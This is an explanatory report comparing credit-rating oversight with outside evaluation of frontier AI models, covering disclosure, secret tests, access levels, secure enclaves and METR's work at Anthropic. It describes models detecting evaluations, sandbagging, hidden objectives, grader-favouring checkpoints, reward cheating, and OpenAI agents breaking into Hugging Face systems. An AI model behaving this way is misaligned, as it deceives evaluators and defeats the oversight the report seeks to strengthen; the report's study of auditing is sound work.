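Published methods also make it easier to compare agencies. Benmelech and Dlugosz compare S&P's seven-year default rate for AAA corporate bonds, 0.14%, with a Moody's figure of 0.31%. The agencies may have calculated these differently, but outsiders can only ask about the difference if both figures are public.

Finally, an open method lets outsiders see when an agency makes exceptions to its model. Griffin and Tang could measure how far one agency's ratings departed from its model only because they had obtained the model's output for each deal. If the agency had printed that output next to each rating, any investor could have seen the gap without the agency revealing any borrower's data. Publishing exceptions would also protect analysts who had good reasons for making them.

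But publishing the method helps only if someone checks the verdict in time. These academic studies all appeared in 2009 or later, after the crash. Before the crash, the arrangers had the strongest reason to study the rating models.

### What AI developers publish

The main public account of a frontier model's tests is its system card, also called a model card, which the developer usually releases with the model. Some evaluators, such as METR, also publish reports. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online catalog, covers 28 cards from nine developers and lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, at 28,000 words. Even a card that long may leave out details a reader would need to repeat the tests.

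*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models and their practices. The index counted an evaluation as reproducible only if the developer had released the code and prompts.

| What the developer disclosed | Developers out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability evaluations | 12 |
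| Code and prompts to reproduce them | 2 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk evaluations at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce them | 1 |
| Names of outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results on how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce them | 0 |

The two developers with reproducible capability evaluations were AI21 Labs and IBM, neither of which makes frontier models. Both release their models' weights, so an outsider can run the same tests on the same model. With a closed model, an outsider who has the code and prompts still depends on the developer to keep the tested version available.

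Developers disclose more about capabilities than risks. One reason, Wan and colleagues suggest, is that good capability results help sell a model, while reports of its risks could increase the developer's liability.

The average score on Stanford's transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this overstates the decline in openness. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the revised ones were stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by CRFM, the Stanford center that produces the index. The scores cover flagship models from spring 2025, so they don't show what the 2026 system cards disclose.

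Outside readers may also end up with less information than private recipients. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes voluntary commitments and recent laws as moving toward private disclosure.

Details missing from a report can change how a reader should interpret a score. A model may solve a problem only if it can run code, and a small change in the prompt may also affect the result. The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model solves a task on 10% of independent attempts, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). One evaluator could therefore correctly report 10% and another 65% for the same model.

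Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance. Too little of it can make a dangerous model look safe, so readers need to know how hard the evaluator tried. A full record of what the model did on each task would also help, because it would show whether the model failed because it lacked the necessary skill, refused to help or had a broken tool.

### Why some test questions have to stay secret

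A developer can use a published AI test much as an arranger could use CDO Evaluator, running it after each round of training and keeping the changes that raise the score. Scores can also rise by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where published questions and answers often end up. The model may then remember an answer it could not have worked out. Figures on the overlap between training data and test questions would help readers judge how much of a score might come from memory, but none of the developers in the index disclosed them.

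An AI model might also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell which were which. Given a random test item and a random item from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an 83% chance of rating the test item as more likely to be a test. Guessing would give 50%, and a simple human baseline scored 92%. The study did not measure whether models behaved differently when they spotted a test. Much stronger models have appeared since then, and they may well be better at spotting tests.

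Keeping test questions secret prevents a model from memorizing them, but it doesn't stop the model from detecting that a situation looks artificial. Preventing that requires more realistic tests. Secrecy is also hard to keep, because an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers sends the questions to the developer and must trust it not to store them or train on them.

Another reason to keep some questions secret is that a detailed test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons could help someone build one, especially if the evaluator published the answers.

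When a test is secret, readers can't see whether the questions are relevant or the answer key is correct, so evaluators shouldn't keep a test secret unless publication would spoil it or cause harm. The transparency index is a good example of a test that can be public. Its team publishes the indicators and showed companies their draft scores, which rose by an average of almost 10 points after the companies responded. The companies knew exactly how to score better, but to gain a point they generally had to disclose or clarify something, which was the purpose of the index. If a test of dangerous capabilities were published, however, a developer could train a model to do badly on the questions without removing the underlying ability.

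### What evaluators can publish anyway

An evaluator that keeps its questions secret can still publish in advance the results that would lead to each verdict. This makes it harder to move the threshold after a disappointing result. The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of the test, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. Once the test is released, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the questions are the original ones, though this doesn't show that the test was a good one.

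Readers also need to know which version of the model the evaluator tested, with which safeguards, and for which risks. A sound assessment with a narrow scope may achieve little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much.

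An evaluator can describe its access without revealing what it saw. It can list the kinds of records it examined, how long it had and which requests the developer refused. Rule 17g-7 already requires rating agencies to disclose limits on their access to documents. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR similarly told readers which conclusions relied on evidence missing from the public report.

Evaluators can publish exceptions just as easily. If a model crosses a preset threshold and the evaluator still judges it safe, the report can give both the original result and the reason for overriding it. Readers can judge that reason, and over several reports they can see whether the exceptions always favor the developer.

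Finally, evaluators can release retired tests, along with the answer keys and the models' responses. METR's 38 tasks were already too easy to show the limits of Claude Mythos 5, so within a few years there is much less reason to keep tasks like these secret. Their release would come too late to affect the original verdict, but it would let other researchers look for bad questions and scoring errors. New tests would need to be different enough that a model couldn't prepare for them by training on the old ones.

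## How much can an outsider learn at each level of access to a model?

Anyone who can send requests to an AI model can show that it is able to do something dangerous. Showing that it is unable to requires much deeper access, and showing that its developer follows a safety policy requires access to records and employees. Even the deepest access now available doesn't let an outsider rule out a dangerous ability with certainty.

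Most proposals for outside testing involve structured access, which lets outsiders use or study a model through controlled channels without receiving its weights. Shevlane developed the idea in 2022, and Bucknall and Trager wrote in 2023 about interfaces for outside researchers. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, in which auditors can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (March 2025) still described most outside assessments as black-box. By September 2026, key AI companies had committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

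### The public interface

An evaluator with black-box access can ask a model for a program that breaks into a computer, then run the program on a test machine. If it works, the model has the ability, and nothing in the developer's files could show otherwise. Similarly, one request that gets past the model's safeguards proves that they can fail.

A failed attempt is much harder to interpret. The cause may be a lack of skill, a refusal, poor elicitation or a classifier, which is a separate program that screens requests and answers.

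The model may also respond differently to evaluators than to other users. Krywko describes an August 2026 experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, which gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer when the person seemed to work at an AI lab. A recognizable evaluator might therefore find a model slightly more cautious than ordinary users would.

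Black-box testing reveals little of the developer's proprietary information, since any customer can query the model in the same way. The evaluator takes the larger risk, because its secret test questions pass through the developer's servers. Anthropic has said that its external evaluations use settings under which it retains no data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

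### Probabilities, hidden reasoning and unguarded versions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each at random from a list of probabilities. An evaluator who can see those probabilities can measure answers that are too rare to turn up in ordinary testing. The chance of one exact answer is the product of the chances of its tokens:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

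Suppose a harmful answer has ten tokens, each with a one-in-four chance of following the ones before it. The model will give that answer about once in a million tries (0.25¹⁰), so someone who sees only the output would need about that many tries to come across it. Someone who can also see the token probabilities can calculate the chance by running the answer through the model once. The chance of the model giving the same harmful information is higher, because it could word the answer in many other ways. Developers have a commercial reason to hide the probabilities, because they would help a rival train an imitation.

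Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide some or all of it from the public. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, much of what researchers know about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, comes from reading this text. Reasoning that reveals bad behavior is strong evidence of it, but a lack of such reasoning is becoming weaker evidence that the model is behaving well. In the Transluce experiment, older models sometimes wrote that they recognized the person they were talking to, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this was no longer visible in newer models.

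An evaluator can use a version with its safeguards removed to test how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that evaluators need such versions to estimate the upper limit of a system's risks. By comparing the versions with and without safeguards, an evaluator can also tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it. Sharing the unguarded version is dangerous for the developer, because anyone who stole the evaluator's login could use a model that refuses nothing.

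Evaluators can also ask for checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, gave checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model extra training to reveal how they weighed a grader's approval against the developer's wishes. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest of recent work by MINT Research, reports the results. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an early checkpoint sided with the grader 40% of the time and a late one 87% of the time. The checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that customers used. But they show that a tendency can grow a great deal during training, and an evaluator who sees only the final model can't tell when it appeared.

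### Retraining the model to expose hidden skills

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Evaluators can use it to look for sandbagging, because a model that already has a skill should need very little training to show it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested this in a contest between a red team and a blue team. The red team trained five models for each game. Some were trained to underperform on at least one kind of test, and the others were benign. The red team could also add harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team. The blue team had to identify the models trained to underperform.

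Fine-tuning worked much better than asking the models in different ways, which was unreliable. After training on a single correct example of the task, the sandbagging models consistently performed at their full level. But some benign models also improved, so an evaluator who treated every improvement as evidence of sandbagging would have wrongly flagged them.

These false alarms are a serious problem for someone who wants to know whether a model is deceptive, but they matter less to someone who wants to know how dangerous it could become, because a thief who stole the weights could fine-tune the model too. For that purpose, the higher score is the right one to use, whether fine-tuning uncovered an existing skill or taught a new one.

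The contest was inspired by a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had teams audit a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Planting a flaw gives researchers a known right answer, which they rarely have. A success shows that a method can find that kind of flaw, but not how often it would find one that arose in ordinary training, which might be much subtler or take a form nobody thought to plant.

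Developers can offer fine-tuning without releasing weights, by running the training on their own machines. An evaluator could still train away the safeguards, deliberately or by accident.

### White-box access

White-box access lets evaluators inspect, and often modify, a model's weights and internal computations. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations during tests and ordinary requests and look for a pattern that distinguishes the two. They can then add or subtract that pattern as the model runs, a technique called steering, to see whether its behavior changes.

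White-box access matters most for models that recognize tests and behave better in them, which is why Apollo Research (2026) calls for it. If an evaluator suppresses the internal pattern that marks a situation as a test and the model starts to misbehave, its good test results were at least partly a response to being tested.

Steering can change a model's behavior simply by damaging it, so the evaluator also has to check that random changes of the same size don't have the same effect. White-box access is also better for exposing a problem than for ruling one out. A detector finds only the kind of pattern its builder looked for, and if steering changes nothing, the model may be honest or the evaluator may have found the wrong pattern.

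The developer risks more here than at any earlier level, since a leaked copy of the weights can't be recalled. Evaluators don't necessarily need a copy, because they can run their tools on the developer's machines. But even the size of the weights file can be a trade secret, according to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), a post by a company that sells secure computing.

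### Documents, training data and staff

A model's internals can't show whether its developer delayed a release after a bad test result, or who had permission to turn off monitoring. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on such procedures as much as on the model. Some of the worst risks may also arise while a developer uses a new model internally, often long before release.

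Outsiders can learn things from training data that they can't learn from the finished model, such as whether the developer trained the model on test answers or rewarded it for cheating. MINT Research describes a proposal by Apollo for three tiers of access to a training run. In the first, outsiders test checkpoints. In the second, they examine the training data, the tasks the model practiced on and the signals used to reward it. In the third, they review how the developer responded to each warning sign. Apollo worries that a series of these responses, each reasonable on its own, could together train a model to hide its bad reasoning.

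A 2026 incident at OpenAI shows the difference these records make. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. METR published their report. According to MINT Research, the scope the investigators had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behavior arose during training. OpenAI reported that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced it. The transcripts were good evidence of what the agents did, but readers had to rely on OpenAI's account of the cause.

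Documents are also hard to interpret without the people who wrote them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. He also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise it can't audit that role's work. Few evaluators could meet that standard.

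Records and interviews create risks for a developer that a model test doesn't. An auditor might learn about unreleased products, security weaknesses or training methods, and would still know about them after the job ends. Training data may also include personal information that the developer has no right to share.

### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues define audits of frontier AI as depending on "deep, secure access to non-public information". They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how thoroughly an auditor has investigated. Each level includes the access given at the level below and adds more.

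| Level | What the auditor sees | Duration | What the audit can miss | When it might be feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions through an interface, with reasoning text and with filters on or off; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Skills that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; staff in several departments | Months at least | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
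| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; all relevant staff | Several years | Compromised monitoring; collusion; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records across the company's computers and short-notice inspections | Continuous | Evasion methods unknown even to well-funded experts | Possibly late 2027 |

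An auditor could vouch for different things at each level. At AAL-1, it might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, it might say that it repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, it could say that the company had disclosed every large training run, because the auditor had tracked the company's use of computing power. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that the company is trying to cheat, as in a treaty between rival countries. Its methods include destroying samples of chips to look for tampering.

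Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say the top two levels aren't yet feasible, and both 2027 dates depend on significant investment starting soon. Their cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. These sums are small for a leading developer, so the main obstacles are probably secrecy, a shortage of auditors and unfinished technology. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic, which began in October 2026, appears to go beyond AAL-1.

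An assurance level is separate from the verdict, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3, with high confidence, that a company's safeguards are terrible. Credit ratings never made this distinction. An AAA rating on a mortgage bond didn't show whether anyone had checked the loans behind it, and before 2008 the agencies generally hadn't. In the proposal's terms, those ratings resembled AAL-1 work, in which the auditor largely takes a client's statements at face value, but investors treated them as much stronger assurance.

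### Showing less while proving more

The simplest way to protect secrets is to control where people can read them. Companies planning a merger often put sensitive files in a "clean room", a closed physical or digital space, and let only a small "clean team" read them. Brundage and colleagues suggest the same for AI, along with monitored laptops and work on the developer's premises. These methods are mature, and the investigators at OpenAI worked on site. But the methods rely on supervision and contracts, and the developer may be able to see what the auditor is looking at.

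Another approach sends the auditor's questions to the data. EleutherAI, a research group, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, have demonstrated how outsiders could query a private training dataset without access to the sensitive data or the model. A more speculative proposal, *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, would have an openly available language model repeatedly check a lab's internal practices on a sealed computer. Everyone would need to trust that model's judgment, including its ability to detect documents written to mislead it.

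The sealed computer in such schemes is a secure enclave, a part of a chip that the machine's own operator can't look into. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used one to test a Google model on questions that Google couldn't see. The procedure works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret number in each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognize the chip's signature.
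2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. The chip computes and signs a hash of each layer of software as it loads, so that any change would show.
4. The developer and the evaluator each compare these hashes with those of the software they agreed to run.
5. If the hashes match, the developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions. Only the agreed results come out.

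Step 4 assumes that both sides can read all the software, but the developer's code for running the model is often secret too. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list allows multiplying two tables of numbers, for example, but not sending data over a network. The evaluator can then be confident that the developer's hidden code won't leak the evaluator's questions.

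OpenMined had rehearsed the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, but only on GPT-2, an old and freely available model, and five rows of a public dataset. In the 2026 pilot, both the model's weights and the test questions were secret. AVERI, a research institute that Brundage leads, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased questions from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind's account of the pilot, reports that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions.

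The protection had gaps. MINT Research reports that some of Google's code could not be inspected or held to the approved list, and that AVERI accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild part of the system software to confirm that it matched its published description. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what was running. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer under test, so the evaluators partly depended on the company they were checking. The security firm CENSUS, which examined the same combination of Intel and NVIDIA hardware on Google's cloud, found that the basic guarantees worked as intended but also found weaknesses to fix.

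Speed is no longer a serious obstacle for black-box tests. *Attestable Audits* (2025) ran a compressed model in an enclave on ordinary processors and found it 100 times slower than on a graphics chip, the usual hardware for AI. Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, and Trask and colleagues estimate the computing overhead at under 5%. MINT Research reports that legal work and code reviews took up more of the effort.

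White-box tools are slower. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested tools for reading activations on a model with about 744 billion weights, spread over eight graphics chips. The enclave slowed the work by about a third. In related timings, a task took 0.445 seconds in the normal fast mode with no enclave, 1.567 seconds with the tools attached, and 2.168 seconds with the tools in an enclave. Using the tools in an enclave therefore took almost five times as long as normal use, but most of the delay came from the tools, which can't run in the fast mode. An evaluator can tolerate that delay for a sample of a few thousand requests.

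An enclave can also help prove that the model customers use is the one an evaluator tested. In *Attestable Audits*, the enclave signs a hash of the model together with each prompt and answer. If the public service ran in an enclave and signed the same hash, a customer could confirm the match. According to Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), Apple, WhatsApp and Google already offer private AI services in which the user's device makes a similar check. Purely mathematical proofs would remove the need to trust a chip, but they slow a model by several orders of magnitude. Gloria Z considers the hardware the biggest problem, because outsiders have no good way to audit the chips.

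Matching hashes would show less than customers might suppose. The hash changes with every update, however trivial, so someone still has to decide which updates call for a new test. It also covers only the files used to compute it, so a developer could keep the same weights and loosen the filters around them without changing the hash, unless the signed software included the filters too. For developers that don't use enclaves, Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested and public models, which is cheaper but less conclusive.

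### Is access evidence?

The title of the Brookings article *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* is a fair warning. An observation is evidence for a claim only if it would have been less likely if the claim were false, and access alone doesn't ensure that an evaluator's observations meet this test.

Take some invented numbers. Suppose that one model in ten is hiding a dangerous ability, and that a weak test clears 95% of honest models and 90% of the ones that are hiding something. After a pass, the chance that the model is hiding something is

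(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%,

hardly lower than the 10% the evaluator started with. A test that clears 80% of honest models and only 20% of the others would bring the chance down to 2.7%. An evaluator with full white-box access could run either test. Even the better one would raise many false alarms, since only about 31% of the models that failed it would really be hiding something.

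The history of credit ratings supports the warning. Analysts at Moody's and S&P already knew about lax lending and mortgage fraud, but the agencies ignored that information, so more access would not have helped much.

But the slogan can be taken too far, because the access an assessor needs depends on the claim being tested. Some tests are impossible without access. For example, an assessor can't find out whether a company overrode its own release rule just by asking skillful questions.

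An evaluator who can get past the filters needs only the public interface to show that a model can do something dangerous. One well-documented success is enough proof.

To support a claim that a model can't do something, an outside evaluator needs a version without safeguards, permission to fine-tune it, generous time and preferably white-box tools to check for sandbagging. Even then, the evaluator can conclude only that a capable team made a specified effort and failed to get the model to do it. This conclusion is more credible if the same team has used the same methods to draw out skills that other people missed.

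**A safeguard works.** To test this claim, the evaluator needs the system exactly as customers get it and details of the safeguard's design, so that it can target the weak points. If a safeguard fails on a fraction p of attacks, the chance that it withstands n independent attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so a safeguard that survives 300 attacks could still fail on about 1% of similar attacks. At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 10,000 successes. The calculation assumes that real attacks resemble the test attacks, but a determined attacker will look for one that the evaluator didn't try, so claims about safeguards go out of date as attackers learn.

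Access to the model hardly helps an auditor check whether a company follows its own policy. The auditor needs decision records and interviews, and it must choose the sample of decisions itself. If one decision in twenty broke the policy, a random sample of 30 would have about a 21% chance of containing no violations (0.95³⁰), and a random sample of 100 would have less than a 1% chance. These figures don't apply if the company picks the sample. The auditor also needs some assurance that the records are complete, which is why Brundage and colleagues want to compare them with the company's use of computing power and protect employees who report missing records.

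## Can an assessor see trade secrets and still report freely?

An assessor usually sees trade secrets at a client's invitation, and the client can limit what the assessor publishes or decline to invite it back. An uninvited assessor can publish what it likes but has to work mostly from public information. Credit rating agencies have worked both ways, and their record suggests that private information is worth having even when it comes with a conflict of interest. AI evaluators face the same choice, and how freely they can report depends heavily on the terms they agree to before they see anything.

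### Which agency spotted fraud first

S&P charges the companies it rates, and they show it private information. Egan-Jones, a much smaller American agency, charges investors and relies mainly on public information. Huang and Wang, accounting professors at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and Pepa Kraft studied which agency's ratings gave better warning of accounting fraud. They used SEC enforcement releases and settled shareholder lawsuits to collect 177 frauds from 1999 to 2018, all at companies that both agencies had rated.

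The researchers started with a model that predicts fraud from signals other than credit ratings, including a score based on a company's accounts, bets against its shares, stock analysts' recommendations and the price of insurance against its default. They then added each agency's negative rating actions, such as downgrades, to see whether the predictions improved. In the table, the changes they report are interpreted as percentage points.

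| Model | Companies classified correctly | Honest companies wrongly flagged | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other signals only | 54% | 46% | 38% |
| With S&P's negative actions | 56.5% | 43.5% | 36.2% |
| With Egan-Jones's negative actions | 55% | 45% | 38.8% |

S&P's ratings helped more than Egan-Jones's, but neither helped much. If 20 of 1,000 companies were fraudulent (a share chosen for illustration), the basic model would catch about 12 of the frauds and wrongly flag about 451 honest companies. Adding S&P's ratings would remove about 25 of those false alarms, and adding Egan-Jones's would remove about 10. The number of frauds caught would hardly change with either.

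The difference in timing is more impressive. S&P began downgrading fraudulent companies up to a year before the fraud came to light, while Egan-Jones began only two quarters before. On average, S&P's first negative action came 83 to 121 days earlier than Egan-Jones's.

Huang and Wang credit S&P's access to the companies it rates. Agencies that work for issuers typically sign nondisclosure agreements and can then read budgets, forecasts and loan contracts. Their analysts also visit the company and meet its executives. A fraudulent company is unlikely to hand over proof of its fraud, but Huang and Wang think an executive's voice or expression may hint at it.

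Access may not explain the whole difference, because S&P also has far more analysts and different methods. A downgrade also isn't an accusation of fraud. Companies that falsify their accounts are often in financial trouble, and S&P may simply have noticed the trouble sooner. An S&P downgrade can make it harder for a company to borrow, which might itself expose a fraud. The sample includes only frauds that somebody eventually exposed.

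The study also concerns ordinary companies, not the structured securities whose ratings failed badly before 2008. S&P has thousands of corporate clients, so losing one would do it little harm. A few investment banks arranged a large share of the mortgage deals, so an agency that upset one bank could lose a lot of business. The study shows that a conflict of interest doesn't always cancel out the value of access, but it can't show that access would have outweighed the conflict in the mortgage market.

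### Opening the hired agency's data to its rivals

Huang and Wang suggest that regulators could make companies share some nonpublic information with every rating agency, including those that investors pay. The SEC had already tried this with structured securities. It adopted Rule 17g-5(a)(3) in 2009, and agencies had to comply from June 2010. The rule works as follows:

1. The arranger promises the agency it hires, in writing, that it will post everything it gives that agency for the rating on a password-protected website at the same time. The promise also covers the data the agency later uses to monitor the rating.
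2. The hired agency keeps its own protected website, which lists the deals it is currently rating and where to find each arranger's data.
3. Any other registered agency can get into both websites free of charge if it certifies each year that it will keep the data confidential and use it only for ratings.
4. That agency can then publish an unsolicited rating, meaning one that no arranger hired it to produce.

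The hired agency may not issue its rating unless it has the arranger's promise. The SEC hoped that rivals would expose inflated ratings, and that arrangers would gain less from dropping a strict agency if that agency could still publish its opinion. A 2008 proposal would have made the data public, but the final rule limited access to the agencies.

Very few unsolicited ratings followed, mostly for commercial reasons. Rating a structured security takes weeks of skilled work and then years of monitoring, and nobody pays for an unsolicited rating. Investors would benefit from a second opinion, but they can all read it for free once an agency publishes it. The agency might also annoy an arranger whose next deal it wants to rate. Agencies have sometimes published short critical comments on a rival's rating instead, which are much cheaper to produce.

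The rule may also discourage agencies from looking at deal data. An agency that opens the data on ten or more deals in a year must rate at least 10% of them, so one that opens 50 must rate at least five. The SEC wanted to stop agencies from browsing their rivals' business without rating any deals themselves, but the condition also adds work for an agency searching for the few deals worth challenging.

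If Huang and Wang are right that analysts learn a lot face to face, an agency that reads only the files posted on the data site is still at a disadvantage. The arranger must also post what it tells the hired agency orally, which gives both sides a reason to say less by phone.

The small number of ratings shows that access alone doesn't produce a second opinion, because someone also needs a reason to do the work. The rule may still have helped, since some arrangers may have behaved better knowing that rivals could see their data.

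A similar data site for AI developers might get more use, because nonprofit evaluators don't depend on winning a developer's next contract. It would also create more risk for the developer. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a secret, ten recipients have almost a 10% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A leaked training method could also be worth far more to a rival than leaked data on home loans.

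### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best-documented case of an evaluator working with a frontier developer's secrets. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

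METR had deep access, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Even so, METR got more access than it had expected.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the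 cause.

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers who doubt that finding can't check the details behind it.

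METR put a summary of the redactions at the top of the report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also told readers that they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, and there are both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy here, since sharing faster methods could speed up AI development. But a developer could use the same argument to withhold almost anything that explains why its research is accelerating.

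Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued in September against relying on opaque judgment in this field. The science of how humans might lose control of AI is young, and companies don't make standardized claims that an outsider could verify. Researchers therefore need to see the evidence to work out what the standards should be. METR's report gives this argument some support. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. When experts who have seen the evidence disagree about what it means, letting other experts see it could help a great deal.

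The assessment still gave the public information it could not have got otherwise. In August, Anthropic's public risk report had said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though a true figure above two was plausible. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

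Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Only someone who had read both versions could point out how much the public wording left out. Anthropic could also redact nonpublic information from METR's separate review of the August report, yet METR still published its view that the company's models had plausibly crossed their early warning threshold.

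### The OpenAI dismissals

A developer's employees can explain documents to an evaluator and suggest which ones to request, but they also have to keep their employer's secrets. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned contact with METR.

OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

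The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter said Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

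Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can be authorized to talk to an evaluator and still share something the company had forbidden, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. Outsiders would need to see the policies and the messages to judge, and OpenAI has published neither. METR released its report on the break-in in late August, before the dismissals, so the dismissals can't have delayed it. Neither account suggests that METR changed its findings.

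The case does show how easily informal contact can be disrupted. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. Nobody has measured whether it did, but that would be a natural reaction. Even if OpenAI was entirely right, an employee who isn't sure what they may share will probably say less to the next evaluator. Because a cautious answer can look complete, the evaluator may never find out what it missed.

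### What the evaluators asked for

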